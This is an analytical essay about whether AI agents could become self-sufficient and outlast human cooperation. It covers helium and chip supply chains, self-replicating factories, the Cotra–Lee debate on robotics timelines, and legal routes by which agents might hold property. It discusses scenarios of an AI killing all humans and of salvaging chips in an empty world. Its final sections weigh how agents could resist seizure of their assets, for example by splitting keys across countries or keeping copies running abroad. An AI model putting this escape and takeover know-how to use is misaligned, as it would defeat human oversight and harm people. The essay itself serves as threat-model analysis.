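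A disruption to the supply of one of these materials can spread, as it did with helium in 2026. Chip factories use helium to draw heat away during production. It is mostly a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar produced about 30 per cent of the world's supply until the war on Iran began in February 2026. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, and its strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

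Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a physicist says neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Yet by November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant closing. SK Hynix had large stocks and several suppliers. By July, the United States had become the main helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). So the chip industry coped quite well with the loss of a major supplier by buying from another country. An AI economy that had lost all human deliveries could not do this, and would need its own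 gas wells and helium plant or a way to make chips without helium.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this dependence to question a well-known scenario in which an AI system kills all humans in the same second. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI Impacts estimates that chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes an extremely complicated supply chain. Much of the knowledge needed for this work has never been written down, and engineers learn it through years of practice. An AI system that killed these people would probably lose its electricity and then its hardware.

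The essay grants that a very capable AI might learn to do all of this itself. But it couldn't be sure without trying, and people would be much more likely to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than one hiding its intentions. It might instead persuade the engineers to help until it had learned enough, but it would have to win over many people in many countries. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might kill everyone anyway, although AI Impacts points out that the usual explanation for why an AI would do so assumes it has long-term goals.

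One commenter replied that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. In the most detailed version of this reply, everyone has died, leaving one AI system as capable as a brilliant human, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. The robots collect another chip and panel to run a second AI, and the two AIs build more robots from scrap. Hundreds of millions of chips are lying in homes and data centres, and the grid's collapse doesn't matter because the panels work without it.

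These AIs would not have to copy today's chip industry. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine patterns on a chip and are far easier to build than ASML's lithography machines. They are also very slow, so human companies can't afford to use them for mass production. AIs with no competitors and plenty of time could make up for the slowness by building millions of them.

The two sides assume very different scales. AI Impacts assumes something like today's industry, with large data centres on a public grid and a steady supply of new chips. In the salvage reply, a few AIs need only enough chips to keep running while they rebuild. At a 9 per cent annual loss, 100 million salvaged chips would still leave about a million after fifty years. Even the twelve firms' 10,000 chips would take 77 years to fall to ten, if the rate stayed constant.

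Cao and colleagues built a useful cluster from discarded parts, which gives the salvage reply some support. But their results suggest that one chip per AI is optimistic. None of their old chips could hold a 70-billion-parameter model alone, and the smallest group they tested with it had 16 chips. The full cluster used about 40 times as much electricity as new chips to produce the same output from that model. The AIs might therefore need many more panels and much more robot labour than the story suggests, particularly at the start.

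I would expect a small group of AIs with good robots to last for decades in an empty world.

In the twelve firms' world, however, there are still people. If people have only stopped helping, they still own and guard the other data centres, so the firms can salvage only what is already on their own site. The firms would have to start building replacements early, because each year they waited would leave them with fewer chips to do the work.

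## Could AI-run machines take over the whole supply chain?

The argument's eighth premise is that AI-run machines can take over the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip. The twelve firms would have to do this before their chips wore out. They would then be self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense, able to keep multiplying indefinitely without any living humans. Her definition, from January 2026, covers the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

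The AI systems would have to do more than keep existing machines running. At first they might fit more copies of themselves onto the same chips by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. The definition also depends on what machines already do. If people were still running the grid when they died, it might fail even if AI systems were able to run every power station. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work.

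In a later issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that no major industry has ever been able to produce anything without people. Farmers have far more machines than they did in the year 1000, but those machines would sit idle without people. An industry reaches what she calls *adequacy* when its machines can first produce anything by themselves. At *parity*, it would lose more output from removing its AI systems than from removing its people. At *supremacy*, it would produce more without people, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. The twelve firms would need more than adequacy, because machines that barely work might wear out faster than they could replace themselves.

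### How a factory could make itself

In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982). It would start as a 100-ton "seed" (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Some robots would dig up lunar soil, and others would melt it into paving for the factory to stand on. A chemical plant would extract useful materials, and other machines would turn them into parts and assemble the parts into more machines.

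The main design problem was *closure*, or how much of itself a system can make. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A closed system can make all its own parts and can power and control the process. The NASA team also asked whether a factory could make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Making a missing part usually requires a new machine, whose own parts may require further machines.

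Full closure, where an industrial system makes all its own machines, is possible in principle because the world's factories together already do this. About a century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close for cars, turning iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished vehicles. But thousands of people worked there. Freitas and Merkle call a factory self-replicating if it makes all its own equipment, even if people control it. Material independence is stricter because it also rules out human labour.

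Smaller systems have more trouble making everything they need. Early studies of factories in space concluded that they could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans must eat because their bodies can't make it. Microchips are the main example, since it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. This is a minor inconvenience for a factory on the Moon, because chips are light enough to send from Earth, but it is a much bigger problem for the twelve firms, since chips are what they most need to replace.

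At 96 per cent closure, a factory still needs 4 per cent of each new machine delivered from elsewhere. Growing from 100 tons to a million would therefore take about 40,000 tons of deliveries.

### A missing bearing

An *input–output table*, which lists what each industry uses from every other, shows how a cheap missing part can stop an economy. Suppose the twelve firms have expanded into three industries, each producing 100 million tokens' worth of goods a year. They can make everything except a set of precision bearings for robots.

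| Millions of tokens a year | Used by power plants | Used by robot factory | Used by chip plant | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Robots | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Chips | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Bearings from outside | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The industries use 190.1 million tokens' worth of inputs and make 99.95 per cent of this themselves. A robot costs 100,000 tokens, so the factory makes 1,000 a year, and each needs one set of bearings that costs 100 tokens. Extra electricity or chips can't make up for a missing set, so

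robots made per year = the smaller of 1,000 and the number of bearing sets available.

If robots last five years, the industries need 700 new ones a year to maintain a workforce of 3,500. Suppose deliveries stop when the firms have 2,000 sets in stock. If the firms make only those 700 replacements a year, the stock lasts almost three years. The workforce then shrinks by 700 a year, and the last robot stops nearly eight years after the last delivery. The power plants and the chip plant also stop, for lack of a part that made up about 0.05 per cent of costs.

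The firms might be able to make a worse bearing. Suppose a crude bronze sleeve shortens a robot's life from five years to *T* years, so that each industry goes through 5/*T* times as many robots. If the firms can move capacity from one industry to another, the three industries can still replace everything they use as long as

0.77 − 1.27/*T* > 0.

The left side, the determinant of the identity matrix minus the table of inputs per unit of output, is positive if robots last longer than about 1.65 years. The economy could therefore sustain itself with a sleeve that lasts two years, but not with one that lasts a year. Low-quality substitutes can bring the supply chain much closer to closure, but only if machines still last long enough to produce their own replacements.

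Human labour can also be a "vitamin part", something the machines need but can't make themselves. If one step in making a robot takes a technician ten minutes and no machine can do it, production depends on the technician as much as on the robot's bearings.

### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (June 2026), Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, has a median estimate of fifty years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening.

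Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which AI systems make all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work robots can't. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. Cotra asks whether about a thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

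Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs as that number falls. An economy that needs a thousand human workers isn't materially independent, but the AIs running it might find a thousand people they could pay or coerce. Finding ten million would be much harder.

### Hands and sensors

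Lee doubts that current robots have good enough bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He and the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots don't even have the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn this skill. Cotra thinks that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do.

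Some of the evidence favours her. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits that he badly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, after training on more demonstrations.

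Physical Intelligence's robots were still unreliable. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that they succeeded about 52 per cent of the time across the challenges. The robot with the key took about five times as long as a person, and the company did not show it opening other locks.

Hardware and control have improved since that assessment in February. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a model that can control a humanoid's whole body and a smaller one that can adapt to a new kind of robot with a few hours of data. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or separate ways it can move.

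*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. Humanoids running Google DeepMind's models worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the required order. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the company did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long the trial lasted or whether the robots kept pace with the line.

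A success rate of 96 per cent may be fine for handling brackets, because somebody can pick up a dropped one, but errors add up over a long repair. A robot that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes would finish only 13 per cent of 50-step repairs. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would finish 95 per cent. For long repairs, robots therefore need either to be very reliable at each step or to notice errors and try again.

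General-purpose language models may help robots recover from errors, since Anthropic found that newer ones are much better at adjusting their strategies. They mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can do real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. The Mercedes trial divided the work similarly, with one model tracking the job while another moved the arms. *Robot-Use Agents* describes slow thinking and internet delays as current limits on language models that operate robots, but these matter less if the language model doesn't have to control every movement.

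### Robots that need repairs

Lee's strongest argument is about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He first saw Starship's delivery robots six years before the debate, when they already seemed to work well. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and low profits have held them back, rather than the lack of a breakthrough.

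Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust a clear trend if robots as capable as people existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as production grows, but he thinks reliability is harder to forecast. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

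Simpler robots already work reliably for long periods. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots handle more than 99 per cent of items successfully, and possibly 99.9 per cent. They also think slow movement is less of a problem than it looks, because a robot that takes four times as long as a person but runs for 20 hours a day does as much in a day as a person does in five hours. But these robots work in places that people designed around them, and people still repair them.

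In the three-industry example, robots that lasted 20 months were barely good enough to replace themselves. The robots in Lee's example, which fail after a week, would fall far short of that unless other robots could repair them cheaply. We can't tell from the Mercedes trial whether its robots would last long enough without figures for how long they ran or what maintenance they needed. For the twelve firms, a clumsy robot that works for five years would be more useful than a skilful one that breaks every month.

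### What fab workers know

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, or *fabs*. Thousands of people in Taiwan know unwritten details, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because it would be profitable. She adds that by the time it matters, AI systems may be good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

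Robots can already learn some physical tasks from little data. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of its challenges, according to Rivière and Denain. But that method requires somebody to demonstrate the task, often hundreds of times. An operator can demonstrate how to turn a key whenever asked, but not how to fix a fault that appears in one machine every three years. AI systems would probably have to watch a fab for a long time, or cause many faults themselves, to learn about the rare ones.

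This makes Lee's objection much stronger against a sudden break with humanity than against a gradual one. The twelve firms could learn from human technicians for years if people were still willing to work with them. If people had already left, the firms would have to relearn the industry's secrets while their chips were failing.

### Who pays to replace the last worker?

Cotra expects companies to pay for much of this automation. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anyone who could build fabs faster would earn a lot. Collier added that American efforts to build fabs run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but questioned whether replacing people would make a fab run much faster, since he assumes that most of its routine work is already automated.

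Lee and Cotra expect different kinds of robots. Lee thinks it will usually be cheaper to pair a specialised machine with a person who brings it parts and fixes it when it jams. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire someone to do the rest and expand the whole system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to eventually do the rest too.

An early example fits Lee's view. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots. FANUC expected the plant to produce about $70 million of output in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million within five years with 200 staff. Output per worker would more than double, but the plant would still need twice as many people.

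Profit therefore gives companies a good reason to automate most of a fab but a weak reason to replace its last worker, which saves only one salary. AI agents trying to run an independent economy would have a stronger reason, because that worker could stop the whole line by leaving. They might pay a million dollars for a robot that saves $50,000 a year, which an ordinary manufacturer would not do.

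### The remaining one per cent

Many jobs outside fabs are also hard to automate. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. These jobs are spread around the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

Suppose the AI supply chain needs the work of 30 million people today. If machines did 99 per cent of that work, the chain would still need 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99 per cent. Most of the difficulty may lie in automating the last 1 per cent.

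Cotra thinks one general technology could take over many of these tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same broad training. Robots would need what Rivière and Denain call *transfer*, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. In February 2026, they considered lack of transfer the main obstacle to wider use. In their closest example of a robot assembling IKEA furniture, the robot could position one kind of plank while a person put in the screws.

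Automation is further along in some factory work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and says they work at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. The connectors hang from flexible cables, which have long been difficult for robots to handle. By November 2026, Google DeepMind's new model had improved on an earlier one by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of task, across more than 200 laboratory tasks. These results are good reasons to expect robots to spread through factories, but they are weaker evidence that robots could fix broken pumps in remote mines.

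An AI economy wouldn't need to copy every job people do now. Lee himself suggests that robots with poor hands could manage if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. The firms could choose designs with fewer kinds of parts, and accept slower chips if those were much easier to make. The NASA team took the same approach to its lunar factory, which had to make only what it needed and whatever product its owners wanted.

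### Machines that grow

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra suggests that very capable AI systems in a data centre could develop tiny machines that copy themselves by directing people and robots to do biological research. Cotra imagines AI systems eventually running inside something like bacteria, which can replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

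Small machines could make closure much easier. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making microchips weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. If it makes one such set a minute, it takes about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, and it still can't make its own frame or motors. They compare it with the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a molecular arm of about 4 million atoms, which would handle its own weight in about 4 seconds if it placed a million atoms a second.

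That arm was only a design. Bacteria show that small things can copy themselves from simple materials, but not that anyone can make such things run an AI model. Lee compares the problem with flight. Engineers build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's efficiency and lands on a branch. He accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks the technology might take decades to develop. We can't learn much about this route from robot trials, and a breakthrough there could make his fifty-year estimate far too long.

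### How fast could robots build robots?

Once machines can make all their own parts, their numbers can grow exponentially. Before the 1980 study, a NASA working group considered how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle report that it would take 6,000 years if the machines made only solar cells, but less than 20 if they first made more machines. To grow from 100 tons to a million in 20 years, the machinery would have to double about every 18 months.

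Humanoid production could grow quickly even while people still work in the factories. Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Lee estimates this expansion would take 10 to 20 years, so the two don't disagree much about its speed. But he counts from the first working prototype with all the relevant human abilities, which he thinks is still a long way off.

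If the twelve firms keep losing 9 per cent of their chips a year, they will have about 4,100 left after Cotra's ten years, but only about 110 after Lee's fifty. Both forecasts assume that people keep building fabs and robots in the meantime. If the firms lost human help today, they would have to do that work themselves with only a solar plant and a few robots, and no mine.

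## Can an AI agent own property, and how can its assets be seized?

Until the twelve firms can make new chips, they need to keep the ones they have. The argument's ninth premise is that agents can keep control of physical assets without legal title, and that people cannot easily seize those assets.

Title and control usually go together. Someone who owns a car normally has the key, and can call the police if a thief drives it away. On the firms' site, the human-owned company has title to the land, the panels and the chips, but the agents run them. The agents also hold the keys to their tokens, but it is unclear whether anyone has title to the tokens.

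### Can an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, such as the right to own land or the duty to pay damages. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporations, ships and municipalities already count. A legislature could add AI systems, but Liebman finds only one apparent case, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot named Sophia.

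Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho was the first, in 2022. *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2023) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, but not to corporations. Utah's stricter law, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids government bodies to grant personhood to an AI system or to recognise it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, points out in its legal challenge, *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), that these bodies include courts. The Utah law also defines personhood to include the rights that companies have, so an AI system cannot have those rights either.

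North Dakota's 2023 law excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's statutes, but Liebman explains that it doesn't forbid granting AI personhood later. Tennessee adopted a similar definition in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

Bills to ban AI personhood have stalled in other states. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. A Missouri bill met resistance from two senators who worried about losing federal money, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*. The sponsors are often more concerned with companies than with machines. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, says in SAN's *States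 rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

Ohio's bill is the most explicit about property. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, AI systems would not be legally "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land, financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system produced or managed would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

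Ohio can deny AI agents title to property, because title exists only in law. But an agent with a token's private key would still control the token and could move it from a server in Columbus. The bill would matter more in court, where a judge would probably treat the twelve firms' tokens as the property of the human-owned company. That company's creditors could then claim them.

The European Union has reached a similar position without a ban. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. Three years later it took the opposite position in a non-binding resolution, passed by 626 votes to 25 and recorded in its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). VUB's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* quotes Parliament's statement that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

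The European Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims win compensation, then withdrew it. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that in October 2026 lawmakers pressed the Commission to bring it back. The Commission replied that national governments had resisted the directive and that other laws already addressed some of the same issues. One of these is the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and requires makers to pay for harm caused by their defective products. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

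### Companies with nobody in them

An agent that can't own property might still control something that can. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
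3. The person transfers assets to the company and resigns.

The company would then have no members, but it could still own land, sign contracts and sue. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule in some states, and that elsewhere two such companies could be each other's members. The second arrangement is not so unusual, because companies often own other companies. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement.

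Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2018 that programs could control most kinds of company in most countries, and thought this was dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because they would have no manager who could be imprisoned. Governments would struggle to stop them because company registries often have no record of who controls a company, and because a company can move its registration to a state that requires less information. States also earn fees from registering companies, which gives them a reason to be lenient. LoPucki's worry about secrecy has become more relevant since March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to it.

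An agent could also use many companies instead of one. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who argues that owners could split an activity among many AI entities with hardly any money in each. A minimum capital requirement for each entity would then be ineffective. Zucca is writing about proposals to make AI systems legal persons, but much the same applies to memberless companies if they are cheap to register.

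Agents would still depend on human recognition. An LLC is a legal person only because a state lists it in a registry. The state can remove it for failing to pay a fee or to keep a registered agent, which is a person or firm with a local address that accepts legal papers. A legislature could also outlaw the arrangement. Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager. A court would have to decide whether that covers a program that an operating agreement obliges the company to follow.

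Trusts rely on people more directly. In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to assets and must manage them for someone else or for a stated purpose. Many American states allow trusts for purposes such as caring for a pet or a grave, so a rich founder might try to set one up to keep an AI agent running. But the trustee has to be a person or a company, and courts can replace a trustee who misbehaves. Courts can also return any money beyond what the purpose requires, which makes a purpose trust poorly suited to building up an agent's wealth.

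The third option is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that uses smart contracts to hold money and usually lets people vote with tokens on how to spend it. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Registered DAOs have the same legal rights as other LLCs and depend on the same registry.

A DAO that avoids the registry may still be taken to court. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a crypto trading program, handed control of the program to a DAO later called Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, accused them of doing this to escape the law. It sued the DAO in September 2022. Since the DAO had no address, the CFTC delivered the papers through a help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

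In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal judge in California held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an association of the people who had voted with its tokens. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down. If all the voters had been AI agents, the CFTC might have found nobody to collect from, but it could still have asked the company that hosted the website to take it down.

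### Property without an owner

If the company that owns the firms' site goes bankrupt and dissolves, the agents don't become the owners, even though they are still running everything. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* (ownerless goods). In the United States, creditors and shareholders have first claim, and a bank has to hand an unclaimed account over to the state after a few years. California extended this rule to digital assets in 2025.

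When an owner deliberately abandons something movable, it generally belongs to whoever takes possession of it next. Only a legal person can acquire ownership this way, so the agents would not own abandoned chips even though they already control them. The first human to carry off an abandoned server would become its owner.

Occupying land can also give the occupier title to it, after between 5 and 30 years in most American states. Again, the agents can't count as the occupiers. A human caretaker who had lived on the site that long would have a better claim.

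People have some protection even for things they don't own. In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who refused to give it back. The court made the goldsmith pay the boy, because a finder has a better right to the thing found than anyone except its owner. An AI agent holding a stolen or abandoned chip couldn't sue someone who took it.

Some software may be impossible to own. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixed people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its developers had given up the power to change or remove most of these contracts. In *Van Loon v. Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not anybody's property, partly because nobody could stop anyone else from using them. The law the Treasury relied on covers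 only property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest, so it didn't apply to them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

This gives agents limited protection. The court was interpreting one statute, which Congress can amend. Its reasoning also depended on nobody controlling the contracts, but the twelve firms would want to control theirs. The coins that people had deposited could be frozen separately, and Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses soon after the sanctions began.

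### Four assets

Suppose the firms control a server hall, a solar plant, $5 million in USDC, and some tokens that they hold with their own keys. People can reach each of these in a different way:

| Asset | Who can act | How | What the agents have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hall | Owner, creditors, police | Walking in, a court order or a search warrant | Any copies of their models and ledger kept elsewhere |
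| Solar plant | Owner, lender, tax office, government | Foreclosure, a tax sale or compulsory purchase | Chips without electricity |
| Stablecoins | The issuer, usually on official orders | An entry on a blacklist | A balance they can see but can't spend |
| Self-held tokens | Anyone who gets the key | Searching a machine, or stealing or guessing the key | Any tokens whose keys nobody has found |

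The company that owns the servers doesn't need a court order to enter its own building. It doesn't have to evict the agents, because they are not tenants, and it also owns the robots by the door. Even if the company prefers to leave the agents alone, a lender that wins a judgment against it can ask the court to have the servers seized and sold.

The chips fill about 1,250 servers, which weigh around 130 kilograms each, or roughly 160 tonnes in total. Removing them would take several truckloads, but turning off the power would be enough to stop them.

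Police have closed large online businesses in this way. Hydra, a Russian-language drug market, had about 17 million customer accounts and 19,000 sellers. On 5 April 2022, German police announced that they had seized its servers in Germany, along with 543 bitcoins worth about €23 million. The market never reopened, but many of its customers and sellers moved to rival sites. The twelve firms' customers could also switch to rivals, and the agents might survive as files on a drive in another country, though they would do nothing until somebody ran them.

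### The solar plant

A solar plant is much harder to move than a server, but it can be seized where it stands. To supply 20 megawatts day and night in a sunny place, the firms need about 80 megawatts of panels. At 500 watts each, that is 160,000 panels, covering more than a square kilometre. Nobody can hide them, and a new owner would probably want to keep them there.

If the human-owned company borrowed money to build the plant and stops repaying the loan, the lender can ask a court to sell the plant or put a manager in charge of it. A tax office can force a sale over unpaid taxes. A government can also buy land without the owner's consent, and in the United States it must pay fair compensation. The compensation would go to the company, even if the agents had designed the plant and paid for it out of their earnings.

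Most of this is paperwork. A clerk changes the name in the land registry, and then a few people have to take over one control room. The batteries are part of the plant, so the chips could lose power at once.

The firms might make this much harder by locking the control room and programming the robots to block the entrance. But the company can call the police because it holds title, and the agents have no legal way to ask for the same help.

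### Stablecoins

A stablecoin balance is the easiest of the four to freeze, because the token's program contains a list of blocked addresses. Circle can add the firms' address with a single transaction. The ledger would still show $5 million, and the agents' key would still produce valid signatures, but the program would reject every transfer.

A freeze can follow a court order or a sanctions listing, and a listing doesn't require a trial. A government normally has to go through a court to keep the money permanently. Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, can also destroy the tokens in a frozen wallet and issue new ones to the authorities. In November 2023 it froze about $225 million linked to investment scams, and in June 2025 American prosecutors asked a court for permanent ownership of the money. An American law passed in July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be technically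 able to freeze and destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

The agents could swap their USDC for bitcoin in seconds if they saw a freeze coming. But issuers have no reason to warn them, and an agent that holds USDC because its suppliers want dollars can't keep all its money in bitcoin.

### Tokens in the agents' own wallets

No company can freeze a bitcoin. To move it, a government needs the private key, and there are several ways to get one.

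In October 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had taken control of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion. They said the coins came from fraud by Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and that Chen had kept the keys himself. They did not explain how they had obtained the keys.

Blockchain analysts had already linked the same coins to an apparent theft in December 2020 from a bitcoin-mining business called LuBian. Its software seems to have made keys from only 32 random bits. That allows about 4.3 billion possible keys, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for keys made properly. A computer trying a million keys a second could test all 4.3 billion in about 72 minutes, so whoever took the coins may have guessed the keys without access to Chen or his computers. Guessing wouldn't work against the twelve firms if they generated their keys properly, which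 AI agents should be able to do.

The legal side of the case is more worrying for an agent. The prosecutors used *civil forfeiture*, a lawsuit in which the defendant is the property itself, in this case the bitcoins. An agent's lack of legal personhood therefore doesn't protect its wealth from a lawsuit. The government has to show that the property is probably connected to a crime, but it doesn't have to convict anyone. Anybody who wants the property back has to file a claim and show a legal interest in it. Chen could do that, but an AI agent could not, because it isn't a legal person. If nobody with a valid interest comes forward, the government can win by default.

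A government can also have legal title to an asset without being able to control it. German prosecutors confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoins from a man who had secretly installed mining software on other people's computers. He served a prison sentence of more than two years without giving up the password. By February 2021 the coins were worth about €50 million, and the prosecutors still couldn't move them.

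It might be easier to get the key from an AI agent. Nobody can threaten it with prison, but police who seize the computer it runs on may find the key in its memory or on its drives. A trusted execution environment would make this harder, but not impossible once police have the server. The Hydra case suggests that servers and the money they control are often close together.

The firms' own token is a special case because outsiders don't want it. If police seized nine of the twelve ledger computers, along with their signing keys, they could assign themselves every token. The agents would presumably then stop accepting that version of the ledger, which would make the police's tokens worthless.

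### Could the money outlast the machines?

Allen and colleagues note that crypto accounts need no registration or identification and that transfers are irreversible. They also warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". The claim that digital wealth is beyond seizure is partly true, particularly if the agents don't keep their keys in one place.

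The firms could split a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and store each share in a different country. Two shares reveal nothing about the key. A raid on the firms' site would therefore get none of the money, and the authorities would need to find shares in at least two more countries before the agents moved the tokens to a new key. Some governments could manage this together, but it would be much harder than raiding a single site.

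Suppose the shares protect tokens worth $50 million and police take the server hall. If copies of the agents are already running elsewhere, they can rebuild the key and rent replacement chips. At $480,000 a day for 10,000 chips, the money would last 104 days without new income. If no copy is running, the tokens stay where they are until someone starts one.

So the ninth premise is fairly plausible for well-protected tokens and weak for the physical assets. The tokens can help the agents recover from a raid, which is an advantage over keeping money in a bank. But the agents still need sellers who will accept the tokens, and any machines they rent will belong to somebody and be within reach of some police force.

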